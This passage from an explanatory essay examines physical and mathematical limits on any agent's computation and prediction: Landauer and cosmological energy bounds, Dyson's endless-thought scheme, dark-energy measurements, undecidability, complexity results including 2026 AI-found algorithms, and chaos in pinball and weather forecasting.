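This calculation doesn't rely on any law of physics. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude. A language model also learns far more facts than any person, so part of the gap may reflect the amount it learns rather than inefficient learning. The brain also begins with structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find. A program could begin with useful structure too, so this doesn't lower the limit, but someone would have to discover that structure. On the other hand, the estimate covers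 only training, and programs could also come to need less computation to run.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) discusses the same limits. One published comment on it objected that the Sun's output is well known, but the numbers for software and chips are so speculative that readers should rely on them far less. This objection is right about software but a little too strong for chips, where the main guess is a single factor. A forecaster who wants a total that depends mostly on physics can leave software out, which lowers the total using Earth's energy from 23 orders of magnitude to 11.

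### Which galaxies anyone could reach

An agent that wanted more energy than the Sun provides could travel to other stars, but the speed of light and the expansion of the universe limit how far it could go. The farther away a galaxy is, the faster the expansion carries it away from us. Since 1998 astronomers have had evidence that the expansion is accelerating, and they call the unknown cause "dark energy". If the density of dark energy stays constant, distances between galaxies will eventually grow exponentially, and a traveller heading for a distant enough galaxy will never reach it.

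Krauss and Starkman calculate in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that a signal sent today would never reach anything now more than about 18 billion light years away. Telescopes can see matter that is now up to about 46 billion light years away, because that matter was much closer when it emitted the light. About 6% of the observable volume is therefore still within reach. Each year of delay puts about one part in six billion of the reachable volume out of range. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours together, so those galaxies will stay within reach.

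A civilisation could bring home much less energy than it could reach. In a later paper, *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman imagine a shell of self-replicating machines that spreads out at almost the speed of light, turns all the matter it meets into radiation and beams the radiation back. Because the energy has to make the return trip, the machines can usefully go only half as far as a one-way signal, which leaves an eighth of the volume. The expansion of the universe also stretches the returning light, so on average only an eighth of its energy arrives. The civilisation therefore gets a sixty-fourth of the energy that was within the horizon. After a correction for the matter in today's universe, this comes to about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, the mass-energy of 2 × 10^20 Suns. Most of that matter is dark matter, which nobody knows how to collect or convert.

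Dividing this energy by Landauer's limit at the lowest possible temperature gives the maximum number of bits that could be processed. A universe with constant dark energy contains faint radiation that never cools below about 2.7 × 10^-30 K, and at that temperature the maximum is 1.35 × 10^120 bits. Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, cannot continue for more than 600 years.

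The limit is very loose. At such a low temperature, typical heat radiation has a wavelength longer than the distance to the horizon, so no machine could be big enough to emit it efficiently. The calculation also assumes that processing each bit uses the full Landauer energy, which a reversible computer could partly avoid.

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculates a similar number for the past. He applies the quantum limit on speed to all the matter close enough for its light to have reached us, multiplying its energy by the age of the universe and dividing by Planck's constant. This gives at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, on about 10^90 bits. Nearly all of these operations would be particles moving and colliding. By a deliberately high estimate, all the computers people had built by 2001 had together performed about 10^31 operations. Reaching 10^120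 from there would take about 440 years if the total doubled every 18 months, or about 90 years if it grew tenfold a year.

The two figures of 10^120 agree partly because both formulas depend on the square of the universe's age in Planck times. But one figure is a limit on the bits a civilisation could process, and the other is a limit on how many times matter could have changed state.

| Source of computation | Amount | Main assumption |
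|---|---|---|
| AI chips in early 2025 | Up to 10^23 FLOP per second | 10 gigawatts at 10^13 FLOP per joule |
| The same power with the best conventional chips | 2 × 10^25 FLOP per second | Epoch AI's factor of 200 |
| The same power at Landauer's limit | 3 × 10^29 FLOP per second | 10 erasures per FLOP, room temperature |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 5 × 10^36 FLOP per second | Chips at Landauer's limit |
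| The Sun's whole output | 10^46 FLOP per second | Chips at Landauer's limit |
| The Sun's whole output for five billion years | 2 × 10^63 FLOP in total | Chips at Landauer's limit |
| All the energy a civilisation could bring home | 10^87 FLOP in total | Krauss and Starkman's energy, room temperature |
| The same energy at the lowest temperature | 10^120 bits in total | Constant dark energy |
| The observable universe so far | 10^120 operations in total | Lloyd's use of the quantum speed limit |

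### Endless thought on finite energy

A finite supply of energy could support an infinite amount of thought, because each thought might use less energy than the one before. In *Time without end*, the physicist Dyson (1979) worked out how a society could use this to think forever. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure rather than its material, so it could move into whatever body suits a cold universe. He also assumed that a copy of a creature built to live at half the temperature would think half as fast. Each thought would then release half as much heat, so the creature would use a quarter of the power.

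Cooling down is not enough, though. The power a creature needs falls with the square of its temperature, but the heat it can radiate falls with the cube. Below some temperature it can no longer get rid of its heat. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the society thinks for only part of the time but radiates heat all the time. Suppose its temperature falls as t^(−p), where t is the age of the universe, and the fraction of time it spends awake falls in the same proportion. Then

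total thought ∝ ∫ t^(−2p) dt

total energy ∝ ∫ t^(−3p) dt.

Total thought grows without limit if p is at most 1/2, and the energy used stays finite if p is more than 1/3. Dyson chose p = 3/8, which meets both conditions. Each time the universe becomes 16 times older, the society's total thought doubles and it uses about 29% of its remaining energy. He calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could last forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

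An immortal society with a fixed number of memory states would eventually have to forget or repeat itself. Dyson therefore proposed storing information in quantities that vary continuously, such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, someone could measure the angle to more digits, but the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of time.

Dyson thought that life in a collapsing universe was doomed, because under his assumptions even a finite amount of thought would take infinite energy. The physicist Frank Tipler concluded almost the opposite. In *Cosmological Limits on Computation* (1986), he argued that a computer can process infinitely many bits only if the universe is closed and its future boundary is a single point. Having a single point as the boundary means, roughly, that signals can keep crossing the shrinking universe until the end, so its parts never lose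 contact. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) explains that such a universe would be finite in space and time but have no limit on its memory, energy or number of computing steps. Tipler's computer would have to fit infinitely many steps into a finite time, so the Planck time is as much an obstacle for it as for the accelerating machine.

Krauss and Starkman attacked the idea of endless thought in an expanding universe. If dark energy is constant, the radiation that never cools sets a minimum temperature, so each erased bit has a minimum cost and a finite supply of energy eventually runs out. They also argued that Dyson's scheme fails in any universe that expands forever:

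- The society needs an alarm clock to end each hibernation. The clock uses energy, and sooner or later it will break while nobody is awake to repair it.
- A cold society gradually loses thermal contact with its surroundings. It will meet only finitely many more particles of background radiation, so cooling becomes harder and harder.
- A civilisation can gather only a finite amount of matter, so its memory is finite and it can't put off erasures forever.

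Dyson later accepted that his scheme fails if the expansion keeps accelerating. According to *The Beginning and the End*, he maintained that it could still work in other expanding universes if life used analog computers, which use continuous quantities instead of bits. Krauss and Starkman have the stronger case, since any analog quantity also has to stand out from noise. But their argument is much firmer for constant dark energy, where physics sets a minimum temperature, than for other universes, where it depends on further assumptions about clocks, radiators and memory.

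### Waiting for a colder universe

If erasing information takes less energy at lower temperatures, a civilisation that can wait might do best to save its energy for later. The background radiation is now at about 3 K and will eventually fall to about 3 × 10^-30 K, at which point a joule could erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested this as a reason why astronomers see no aliens, since advanced civilisations might already exist but be dormant.

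Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilisation doesn't have to put its waste heat into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of other places that can take the disorder from erased bits. For example, a civilisation with a hot rock and a cold rock can run an engine on the heat flowing between them, use the engine to erase bits, and put the disorder into the cold rock. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the rocks are from reaching the same temperature. The temperature of the sky doesn't affect this number, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting for the sky to cool.

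Waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to a single temperature. From then on, its only resource is the temperature difference between that matter and the cooling sky. It would gain almost nothing by using each small drop in temperature as it comes, but could perform vastly more erasures if it waited for the lowest temperature. Even then, Bennett and colleagues doubt that the full gain is available. That gain requires, for example, that photons have no mass, or a mass below about 10^-35 electronvolts, and experiments have only ruled out masses above 10^-18 electronvolts.

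This reply doesn't change the limit of 10^120 bits, but it does change what a forecaster should expect an agent to do if it wants as much computation as possible. Stars are burning their fuel and galaxies are drifting out of reach, so such an agent has a reason to start collecting matter now.

### Is dark energy constant?

Whether the total amount of computation is finite depends partly on measurements that astronomers still dispute. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps millions of galaxies. Their distribution contains a pattern of known size, which astronomers use as a ruler to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. In 2025 the DESI team combined its map with observations of supernovae (exploding stars) and the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. The combined data differed from what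 constant dark energy would predict by 4.2 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a difference at least that large about once in 40,000 tries.

The evidence has since weakened but not disappeared. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, report that better calibration of the supernovae reduced the disagreement to between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma. Physicists usually require 5 sigma for a discovery. By one calculation, 3.2 sigma corresponds to odds of only about 5 to 1 in favour of dark energy that changes over time. Lahav and Shah conclude that the case is "Not Proven".

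Other analyses from 2026 gave similar results. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, combined 2,884 supernovae, the largest such sample, with other data and found a disagreement with constant dark energy of 3.1 to 3.3 sigma, depending on the statistical method. A comparison that also penalises the more complicated model showed only a weak preference for changing dark energy. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, found 2.2 sigma using only the Dark Energy Survey, a six-year survey from Chile, and 3.0 sigma after adding DESI and the microwave background. The result was still 2.6 sigma without the supernovae, so their calibration can't be the whole explanation. But *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) cites several analyses that describe the signal as fragile, including one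 that slightly favours a constant.

The question was still open in November 2026. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey don't quite fit the standard theory. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Lahav and Shah think the Rubin Observatory's supernova survey could settle the question within a few years if its measurements stay close to today's values.

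If dark energy is fading, matter could dominate the universe again, in about 6 billion years in Lahav and Shah's example. The expansion rate would then fall towards zero, leaving no permanent horizon and no minimum temperature. Galaxies that now seem permanently out of reach would become reachable, and the limit of 10^120 bits would no longer apply. The case for a finite total would then depend on Krauss and Starkman's more general arguments. However, this scenario extends a simple formula far beyond the past data it was fitted to. If dark energy instead grows stronger, the limits become much tighter.

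Tipler's scheme needs the universe to collapse. Schilling calls that a remote possibility, and Lahav and Shah say the data don't favour the models that lead to it. The total amount of computation is therefore probably finite, but a forecaster shouldn't treat 10^120 as a settled number.

### Infinite time and finite intelligence

If dark energy does fade and Dyson's scheme works, his society would think infinitely many thoughts, but at every moment it would have finite matter, power and memory, so its intelligence would be finite too. It would also think more and more slowly. When the universe is a million times its present age, a thought that takes a person one second would take the society almost nine hours on average, including time spent asleep. Tipler's computer would get faster instead, but at any time before the universe ends it too would have completed only finitely many steps.

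An agent with endless time could eventually finish any calculation that fits in its memory. Endless time wouldn't help with a problem that needs more memory than the agent has, or with a decision it has to make before a deadline.

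## Problems that more computing power barely helps with

Even a computer with unlimited time and memory couldn't answer some questions. Many more questions have answers that take too much computation to find. Both limits are mathematical, so a better chip or a bigger power supply doesn't remove them.

### Questions that no program can always answer

Turing proved that no ordinary computer can solve the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about at least one program.

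In 1931 Kurt Gödel had proved a related theorem, that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a program could list leaves some statements of arithmetic neither provable nor disprovable. One way to see why is through the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. If such a set of true axioms settled every statement of arithmetic, a program could solve the halting problem by listing all possible proofs until it found one showing that a given program stops or one showing that it never does.

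Raye argues in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that theorems like these limit every superintelligence. He relies partly on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result from whether a program stops to anything else it might do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it does. Raye concludes that, in general, a superintelligence could predict another one only by simulating it, which would take at least as much computation as running it.

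The theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but it may still be possible to understand a particular program. For example, it is easy to see that a program to print the first ten square numbers will stop. Two agents that wanted to understand each other could also write their software so that proofs about it are easy.

Research on very small programs gives some idea of how large a program must be before standard mathematics can't settle whether it stops. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which Turing machines with five internal states eventually stop when started on a blank tape. Of those that stop, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. But mathematicians have built a machine with fewer than 750 states that stops only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict each other. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, and nobody can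 prove this from the axioms alone.

Raye makes a similar argument about compression. Most strings of bits have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings to describe. Fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. He infers that history, turbulence and ecology mostly have to be recorded fact by fact. But the theorem is about strings picked at random, and real-world data don't arise that way. For example, a table of a planet's positions over a century can be reduced to a few numbers and a law of motion.

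The halting problem is decidable for a real computer, because its memory is finite. A machine with 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90. If it runs for more steps than that without new input, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. An observer could therefore find out whether it halts by waiting, but that could take about 2 × 10^90 steps. Undecidability explains why nobody can run AIXI exactly, but a finite agent usually runs out of time or computing power long before undecidability limits it.

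### The cost of trying everything

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number seems hard, but checking them takes only a multiplication. PSPACE limits memory in the same way but allows any amount of time. It is also the class of problems that a computer with access to time travel could solve efficiently. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most researchers think the three classes are different.

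The best-known problem in NP is 3-SAT. It consists of n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the choices, such as "Anna works on Monday, or Ben does, or the shop stays closed". The task is to find out whether some set of choices meets every condition. A fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A problem with this property is called NP-hard, and an NP-hard problem that is itself in NP, as 3-SAT is, is called NP-complete.

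The obvious method is to try every combination. With n yes-or-no choices there are 2^n combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. All the AI chips of early 2025, running together at 10^23 operations per second, could have performed about 3.2 × 10^30 operations in a year. If checking a combination took one operation, they could have searched every combination of 101 choices in that time.

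If computing power grew by a factor of 10^32, which is Forethought's total for using the Sun's whole output, the search could handle 106 more choices, or 207 in all, because 10^32 is about 2^106. For a problem where the computation needed grows with the square of the input size, the same factor would allow inputs 10^16 times larger.

| Steps needed for an input of size n | Largest n with 3.2 × 10^30 steps | Largest n with 10^32 times as many |
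|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 101 | 207 |
| 2^√n | about 10,000 | about 43,000 |
| n³ | 1.5 × 10^10 | 6.8 × 10^20 |
| n² | 1.8 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^31 |

### Whether this caps intelligence

Raye uses the same arithmetic to argue against superintelligence. Planning, scheduling and design all involve choosing among combinations, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If P and NP differ, no reasoner has a fast method that always works. Since physics limits the number of operations, it seems that even an enormous increase in computing power would make an agent only slightly better at planning.

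The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the agent having to search blindly through the hardest cases. P and NP are defined by the worst case, so a problem is outside P if every fast method fails on some inputs, even if those never come up in practice. Engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers to check chip designs with hundreds of thousands of yes-or-no variables, which would be hopeless if each extra variable doubled the work.

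These programs succeed because real problems have structure. The conditions in a chip design mostly link neighbouring parts, so a solver can often deal with one part at a time. Geometry also helps in finding the shortest route through n cities on a flat map. That route never crosses itself, so the number of steps the best exact methods need grows roughly like 2^√n instead of 2^n.

An agent can also use experience to narrow its search. Suppose it faces 1,000 yes-or-no choices and guesses all but ten correctly, but doesn't know which ten are wrong. There are about 2.7 × 10^23 ways to change up to ten guesses, compared with 10^301 combinations in a blind search. At one operation per combination, the AI chips of early 2025 could together have tried them all in three seconds. *Learning Augmented Exact Exponential Algorithms* (Belova, Dementiev and Sagunov, 2026) shows that predictions can speed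 up a family of the best exact methods for NP-hard problems.

Encryption software picks keys at random so that an attacker has no pattern to learn. Even with 10^32 times the computing power of 2025, trying every 256-bit key on ordinary computers would take hundreds of trillions of years. An attacker would instead need a weakness in the cipher or, more likely, an employee's mistake.

Often an agent doesn't need the best answer. A delivery company that finds a route 1% longer than the shortest has lost very little, and for cities on a flat map, efficient methods can get within any chosen percentage of the optimum. Other problems are hard even to approximate. In a network of people, it is NP-hard to find the largest group who all know each other, or even a group guaranteed to be at least a thousandth as large.

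The reply most relevant to intelligence is that agents can invent better algorithms. In 1999 Uwe Schöning published a simple one for 3-SAT. It makes n choices at random, picks any condition that fails, changes one of the choices in it at random, and repeats this 3n times before starting again. The expected number of restarts grows roughly like (4/3)^n. On the chips of 2025, this method could handle about 220 choices in a year, even after counting the hundreds of steps in each try. Exhaustive search needs 10^32 times as much hardware to reach 207, so for this problem the better algorithm helps more than using the Sun's entire output would.

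Complexity limits what an agent can achieve by brute force, and it probably makes certain tasks impossible for any agent. But it doesn't cap ability just above the human level. Human planners face the same exponential growth and still get a lot done, and nobody has shown that they already use the best shortcuts.

### Soap films and quantum computers

A physical system can fail to solve a hard optimization problem because it settles into a nearby low-energy state, which need not be the lowest. For example, finding the shortest network that connects a set of points is NP-hard. If someone dips two glass plates joined by pegs into soapy water, the film that forms between the pegs tends to shrink, which could produce the shortest network. Aaronson tried this for *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network, but with more pegs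 it often settled into a longer one.

Aaronson suggests treating the hardness of NP-complete problems as something like a law of physics, comparable to the ban on faster-than-light signals. Under this principle, no physical device can solve such problems efficiently. This conjecture goes further than P ≠ NP, which concerns only ordinary computers. The evidence for it is again the record of failed proposals, in this case for devices that would solve these problems efficiently.

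Quantum computers are the most serious candidate because they exist. In theory they can factor numbers efficiently, but factoring probably isn't NP-complete. For an unstructured search over n yes-or-no choices, the best quantum method takes about 2^(n/2) steps, so a machine 10^32 times faster could handle 212 more choices, compared with 106 more for an ordinary computer. Adding machines helps less, because a hundred quantum computers finish such a search only ten times as fast as one. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that the new proof rules out another possible route. A quantum computer can't answer any yes-or-no question about a huge string of random bits vastly faster than an ordinary computer can. Most researchers already doubted that it could.

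### Proved limits and conjectured ones

Some problems provably take exponential time. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this for chess on an n × n board, provided that the rules don't limit the length of a game. Their theorem holds for every possible algorithm, but it doesn't apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 board, where the number of positions is fixed.

Most claims that a problem is hard are weaker than this, because they rest on a conjecture that no better algorithm exists. The main evidence is usually that many people have looked for one without finding it. In 2026, AI systems tested several of these conjectures.

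Two of them concerned problems already in P. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. For decades researchers had improved on these methods only slightly, and they conjectured that the exponents 2 and 3 were the best possible. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both conjectures by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

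Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, which adapts a known method for multiplying matrices by skipping every operation that contributes only to unwanted entries of the result. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea with other methods and failed. Researchers had spent years proving that a fast solution to one problem would give fast solutions to others, mainly as evidence that all of them were hard. Because of those proofs, the new speed-up also applies to many other problems.

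In practice the change is tiny. With a trillion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves about 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. A 10^32-fold increase in computing power would allow inputs 1.015 × 10^16 times larger, compared with 10^16 times larger under the old exponent. The 106-choice calculation doesn't change, since the new method doesn't speed up satisfiability. The refutation of the conjectures matters more to a forecaster, because it showed that experts were wrong to regard the central problem as reliably hard.

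Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. In a unique game, each point of a network gets one of k labels, and each link has a rule that allows only one label at one end for each label at the other. If every rule can be satisfied, the labels are easy to find, because choosing one point's label determines the labels of all the points connected to it. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes NP-hard when a few rules have to be broken. With enough labels, it would be NP-hard even to tell networks where 99% of the rules can hold from networks where at most 1% can, and the same would be true of any percentages closer to 100 and 0.

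A proof that OpenAI released in October 2026 shows that, if P ≠ NP, there is a limit to how good an approximation efficient methods can guarantee for some problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the proof comes with a certificate that a computer can check, although hardly any human had understood the argument at the time. One of the affected problems is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An efficient method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. Researchers suspected that no efficient method could guarantee more, and the proof confirms this under the same assumption. Approximate answers are still often good enough, but finding an exact answer by exhaustive search takes as much computation as before.

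### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The conjecture closest to the 106-choice calculation was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the conjecture concerned the worst case. ETH held that the number of steps needed for 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some constant ε above zero. Schöning's method has an ε of about 0.415, and under ETH, better algorithms could lower this number but never bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

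ETH is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed within a day, with a computer-checked proof. Both algorithms take at most

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

steps, where O hides a constant factor. The exponent, divided by n, now falls to zero as n grows. It falls extremely slowly. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the exponent for a million variables would still be 97% of n.

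The real constants are far worse. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improves the method, but estimates that even the improved version beats the best earlier algorithms on general 3-SAT problems only beyond about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates that the better of OpenAI's two versions is an exhaustive search on any problem with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. By Lloyd's estimate, the observable universe could store about 2^299 bits, so these algorithms don't help with any problem that could be written down, including those with 101 or 207 choices.

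A practical successor may be possible, but it would need a new idea. Majdoddin proves, in a simplified model of the running time, that no algorithm built on the same general plan could win with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables.

In theory the refutation changes more. Hundreds of results had the form "if ETH is true, this problem takes at least so many steps". *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them survive in a slightly weaker form. It replaces ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. This hypothesis holds that satisfiability problems of length L can't be solved in 2^(L^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this. For the traveling salesman on a flat map, ETH implied that no method could do substantially better than 2^√n steps, and the Satisfiability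 Hypothesis still implies that none can get down to 2^(n^0.49).

The new algorithms also don't help equally with all NP-hard problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists some that they speed up, such as choosing the fewest junctions in a road network so that every road has a chosen junction on at least one end. If the chosen junctions must also form a connected network, the algorithms give no evident speedup. The natural way to express this condition in 3-SAT needs about n log n variables for n junctions, and the extra variables cancel the saving.

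If the Satisfiability Hypothesis also proved false, the consequences could be larger. A practical algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^√n steps would handle about 10,000 choices on the chips of 2025, so the figure of 101 would be too low by a factor of about a hundred. Brunner and colleagues already list weaker hypotheses that could be used instead.

### Proofs from both sides

Computer scientists can be surest of a limit when they have both an algorithm and a proof that no algorithm does better. This happened for matrix multiplication in November 2026. The school method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI has proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For tables with a million rows, lowering the exponent from 3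 to 9/4 cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 30,000, ignoring constants. It took intelligence to find that saving, but even a more intelligent agent could not lower the exponent below 9/4.

Hard problems rarely have such exact answers. In the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. Their proofs concern the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers much like the determinant but without the minus signs. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of n. Anthropic's bound is

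e^(c · (ln n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. If c were 1, a table with 100 rows would need at least 2,000 operations, fewer than its 10,000 entries. The best known method takes about 10^30. The theorem settles a famous question about growth, but it leaves almost the whole gap between 2,000 and 10^30 open.

P versus NP itself was still open on December 3, 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. Aaronson had put the probability that P and NP differ at 97%, lowered it to 95% when ETH was disproved, and raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. He now feels a proof of P ≠ NP is "not far".

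Proving that SAT requires exhaustive search means ruling out every possible faster algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, rejected a published claim to have proved this because it made an unjustified assumption about how all such algorithms work. Poe made a similar unjustified assumption about how any chess machine must work.

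Even a correct proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough for a forecaster to work out how many choices an agent can handle. It would show that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, the number of choices, but not how soon. A proof that P = NP might be just as uninformative. If the fastest method took n^100 steps, 3-SAT would be in P, but that method would need about 10^231 steps for 207 choices, while exhaustive search needs only about 10^62.

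## Limits on predicting and steering the world

An agent with all the computing power a problem needs can still get the answer wrong because it lacks data. In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence separates what Laplace's perfect prediction requires into the laws of nature, data and computation. Intelligence helps least with the data, because thinking alone can't reveal where a particular molecule of air is.

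### Why better measurements add so little

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error at the start is δ, then after a time t it is on average about

error(t) = δ · e^(λt)

where λ depends on the system and measures how fast errors grow. Suppose a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ. Setting δ · e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

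T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

An error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in the time 1/λ, the system's characteristic error-growth time. An agent that measures a million times more precisely extends its horizon by ln(10^6)/λ, or about 14 times the error-growth time. If the error-growth time is one day, the agent gains about two weeks, and gaining another two weeks takes instruments a million times more precise again. Heninger and Johnson describe these returns as logarithmic. They add that some error always remains, because every instrument has finite precision and because heat and quantum effects disturb everything at small scales.

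### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, applies this to a simplified pinball table. Three round disks with a radius R of 2 centimetres stand in a triangle, with gaps L of 5 centimetres between them. A ball bounces among them without friction. Heninger follows two possible paths of the ball that start out parallel, a tiny distance db apart:

1. A ball that is off centre by a distance b hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. The two paths therefore hit at angles that differ by dθ = db/(R cos θ), which is at least db/R.
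2. Reflection doubles the difference, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of 2dθ to each other.
3. The ball travels at least L before it hits another disk. By then the paths are at least 2L · dθ apart, which is at least (2L/R) db.

With these numbers, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. An error the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. An agent that knows the starting position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Measuring it a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces.

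Heninger justifies the atomic limit partly by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but for an 80-gram ball, that principle allows a precision of about 4 × 10^-17 metres over one second. The roughness of real surfaces and the vibration of their atoms are better reasons to stop at 10^-10 metres. The correction hardly matters, because the extra precision would add only about nine bounces.

Perfect data wouldn't make every system predictable either. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes physicist Cristopher Moore's design for an imaginary pinball machine whose bumpers can carry out any computer program. The ball leaves the box when the program finishes, so a general method for predicting whether it ever leaves would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The design requires the ball's position to be exact to infinitely many digits, so this result doesn't apply to real pinball machines.

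### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Meteorologists usually call a forecast useful if its pattern of departures from the seasonal average correlates with the real pattern at 0.6 or higher. By this standard, *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* by Zhang, Sun and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten days in 2019, up from seven days thirty years earlier.

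Zhang and colleagues also tested how much forecasts would improve with better data. They ran a leading weather model several times from starting conditions that differed by a tenth of today's measurement error. After 15 days, one run had slightly warm weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States. In reality, northern Europe had a cold spell and most of the United States was close to normal. They conclude that cutting the initial error tenfold would extend the forecast range by at most five days.

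In the atmosphere, each further tenfold improvement may add less than the last, rather than the same amount as in the formula for T, because errors in small patterns, such as thunderstorms, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as winter storms. Suppose errors take one day to spread from patterns 500 kilometres across to patterns twice that size. In a standard model of turbulence, each step at half the size takes 63% as long, so the steps take 1 day, 0.63, 0.40, 0.25 and so on. Infinitely many of them add up to only 2.7 days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described this effect in 1969, and some meteorologists call it the "real butterfly effect". If the atmosphere works this way, even vanishingly small errors ruin a forecast after a fixed time, probably about two weeks.

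AI has improved forecasts without removing this limit. *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AI system the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began using in 2025 has errors 5 to 15% lower than those of the centre's physics-based model for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. For rain and snow, the AI system can forecast up to one day further ahead with the same accuracy. Forecasting weeks three and four remains very difficult.

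The best AI weather models don't show the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They trained neural networks on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables reproduced the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals. The same trade-off appeared in the AI weather model Pangu-Weather, whose version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps.

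Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small processes on large ones without inheriting their errors. Researchers disagree about whether this is a strength. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) tests four recent models and concludes that future ones need better physical constraints to predict weather patterns and extreme events reliably.

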